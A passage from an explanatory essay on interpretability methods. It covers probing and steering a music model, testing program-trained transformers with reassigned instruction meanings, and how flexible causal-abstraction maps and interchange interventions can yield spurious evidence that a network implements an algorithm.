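The music stayed well formed, with structural errors in at most 2.9 per cent of the steered continuations. Silberschein and colleagues also measured how far the music was from Bach's chorales. The distance rose from 80 without steering to 85 for the relative minor and 107 for the parallel minor. For comparison, Bach's fugues are at a distance of 196.

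The study has no comparison with random directions of the same length. It also lacks a control task, an untrained network and an input-based baseline, so we can't tell how much of the probes' accuracy comes from simple cues such as the most recent notes. Silberschein and colleagues tried several strengths for each push and reported the one with the strongest effect, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would be on new chorales.

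The lack of a comparison with random directions matters most for the mode results. Almost any strong disturbance might make a model less likely to choose the obvious chord, and the scattered results for mode look much like that. The key results are harder to explain this way, because two different pushes each led to the chord that music theory predicts, and a random push would be unlikely to do so even once. They are therefore fairly good evidence that Aria's choice of chord depends on the directions the key probe found. The mode results do not rule out that mode also matters, since the mode probe may have found a poor direction.

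Silberschein and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of the relative minor to the probe's tendency to confuse relative keys, which suggests that the model represents them close together. This may be right, but if two keys are close together, one might expect a shorter push to be enough to move between them. Varying the length of the push for many pairs of keys could help settle this.

### Changing the meaning of the symbols

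An intervention can also distinguish what a network has computed from what its probe has learned to compute. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data included examples of the grid before and after each program ran, but never the robot's position or direction partway through. Probes could still read such intermediate states from the network's hidden states, and they became more accurate as the transformer's training went on.

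The hidden states might only record the instructions, and the probe might have learned to carry them out. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions new meanings. They kept the programs and hidden states the same, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained a new probe to predict this from the hidden states.

For example, suppose the instructions "move" and "turn right" exchange meanings, and a robot that faces north receives the program "move, turn right, move, move". Under the original meanings, it takes one step north, turns east and takes two more steps. Under the new ones, it turns east, takes one step, then turns twice and ends up facing west. A probe should do about equally well with either set of meanings if the hidden states only record the instructions, but worse with the new meanings if the network has computed the robot's states under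 the original ones. Jin and Rinard found that probes did markedly worse with the new meanings, which is good evidence that the network had done part of the computation of the robot's states.

The new meanings must not make the new states easy to derive from the old ones. If "turn left" and "turn right" exchanged places, every path would become its mirror image, and a probe could read the new states from the old ones by exchanging two labels. The new states must also be about as hard to compute from the instructions as the original ones, or the difference in scores may reflect only a difference in difficulty. A researcher can check this by fitting both probes to an untrained network, where neither set of meanings should have an advantage.

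The same test would work for Othello. A researcher could replay the move lists under a rule in which trapped discs change colour only along diagonals, and train a probe on the resulting boards. However, the test leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot show whether the network's predictions depend on the states it has computed.

### When the map does the work

In the two-bit example, we knew which direction to swap. In a real network the researcher has to find it, commonly by training a map φ that rewrites the hidden state as a new list of numbers of the same length. The researcher sets aside some of these numbers for each variable in the hypothesised algorithm, swaps them between inputs, and converts the result back into a hidden state. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. If the match is good, the researcher concludes that the network implements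 the algorithm. This idea is known as *causal abstraction*.

The map is normally a rotation, so each variable corresponds to a fixed set of directions. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

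1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
3. In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm can be placed in order along the layers of the network.
5. The network solves the task, and so gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Because every input has its own hidden state, φ can identify the input from that state, run the algorithm on it, and output the algorithm's variable v along with a record w of the whole input. Without a swap, φ maps v and w back to the original hidden state, and the network gives the right answer by condition 5. If v is replaced with the value from another input, the new combination of v and w never occurs naturally, so φ can map it to any unused hidden state. Condition 3 guarantees that at least one of these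 states makes the network produce the answer the algorithm requires, so φ can map the combination to that state.

The map then computes the concept itself, just as a readout can recover a list of chess moves and replay the game. A powerful enough map therefore gives swapping the same weaknesses as probes, which it was meant to avoid.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets condition 2. Condition 3 can fail when a network has more possible outputs than its last layer can separate, but this seems rare in practice.

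Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a perfect map may exist without anyone being able to find it. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The hypothesised algorithm determines whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the name that has not been repeated. With a nonlinear map, the IIA was almost perfect for Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, a nonlinear map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a small random network.

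An algorithm that only copied the first input and then computed the answer was harder to match. Its IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited size. The IIA was low when they tested the sentence-completion maps on names that had not occurred in training, apparently because the maps had memorised facts about particular names. The maps in their other experiments did work on new examples, so an ordinary test set is not enough to expose the problem.

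Restricting φ to rotations makes the claim testable again. A rotation cannot look up each input separately, because it uses the same directions for all of them. A high IIA then means that some fixed set of directions carries the variable, and that exchanging the values along them changes the output as the algorithm predicts. For the largest Pythia model for which maps were trained, the IIA with rotations came close to perfect only at the end of the model's training and roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the IIA with nonlinear maps was almost perfect throughout.

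This restriction can make the test miss concepts, since some networks store them nonlinearly. The recurrent networks that keep each symbol at a different order of magnitude would probably fail a test with rotations even though they use what they store. Nonlinear storage may be uncommon in large models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But researchers had mostly searched with linear methods, which would not have found one. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to expect a linear code, but acknowledge that they don't have a general rule for how much complexity to allow.

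Even with a linear map, an intervention can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues on this problem, which can again be illustrated with two numbers. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is x, which is +1 or −1, but the network ignores it. The second number affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. Swapping along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a source with x = +1 to a base with x = −1 changes the base from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes, and the opposite swap would change it the other way. The output appears to follow x, although x has no effect on it in normal use.

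*Parasite Features* (2026) describes related cases in which a map links causally unconnected features that together behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper shows that some linear maps pick out such features and that the risk grows as maps become more flexible.

A researcher can guard against these errors by choosing the type of map before seeing any results, fitting the same type of map to an untrained network, and testing it on inputs with new names or symbols. The swapped hidden states should also resemble ones that occur naturally. In the example with two numbers, a 1 in a place that is otherwise always 0 would reveal the problem. The Othello edits avoid much of this problem because the probes that guided them were trained only to predict the board, whereas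 a map trained to produce the right outputs can much more easily create the effect it is supposed to detect.
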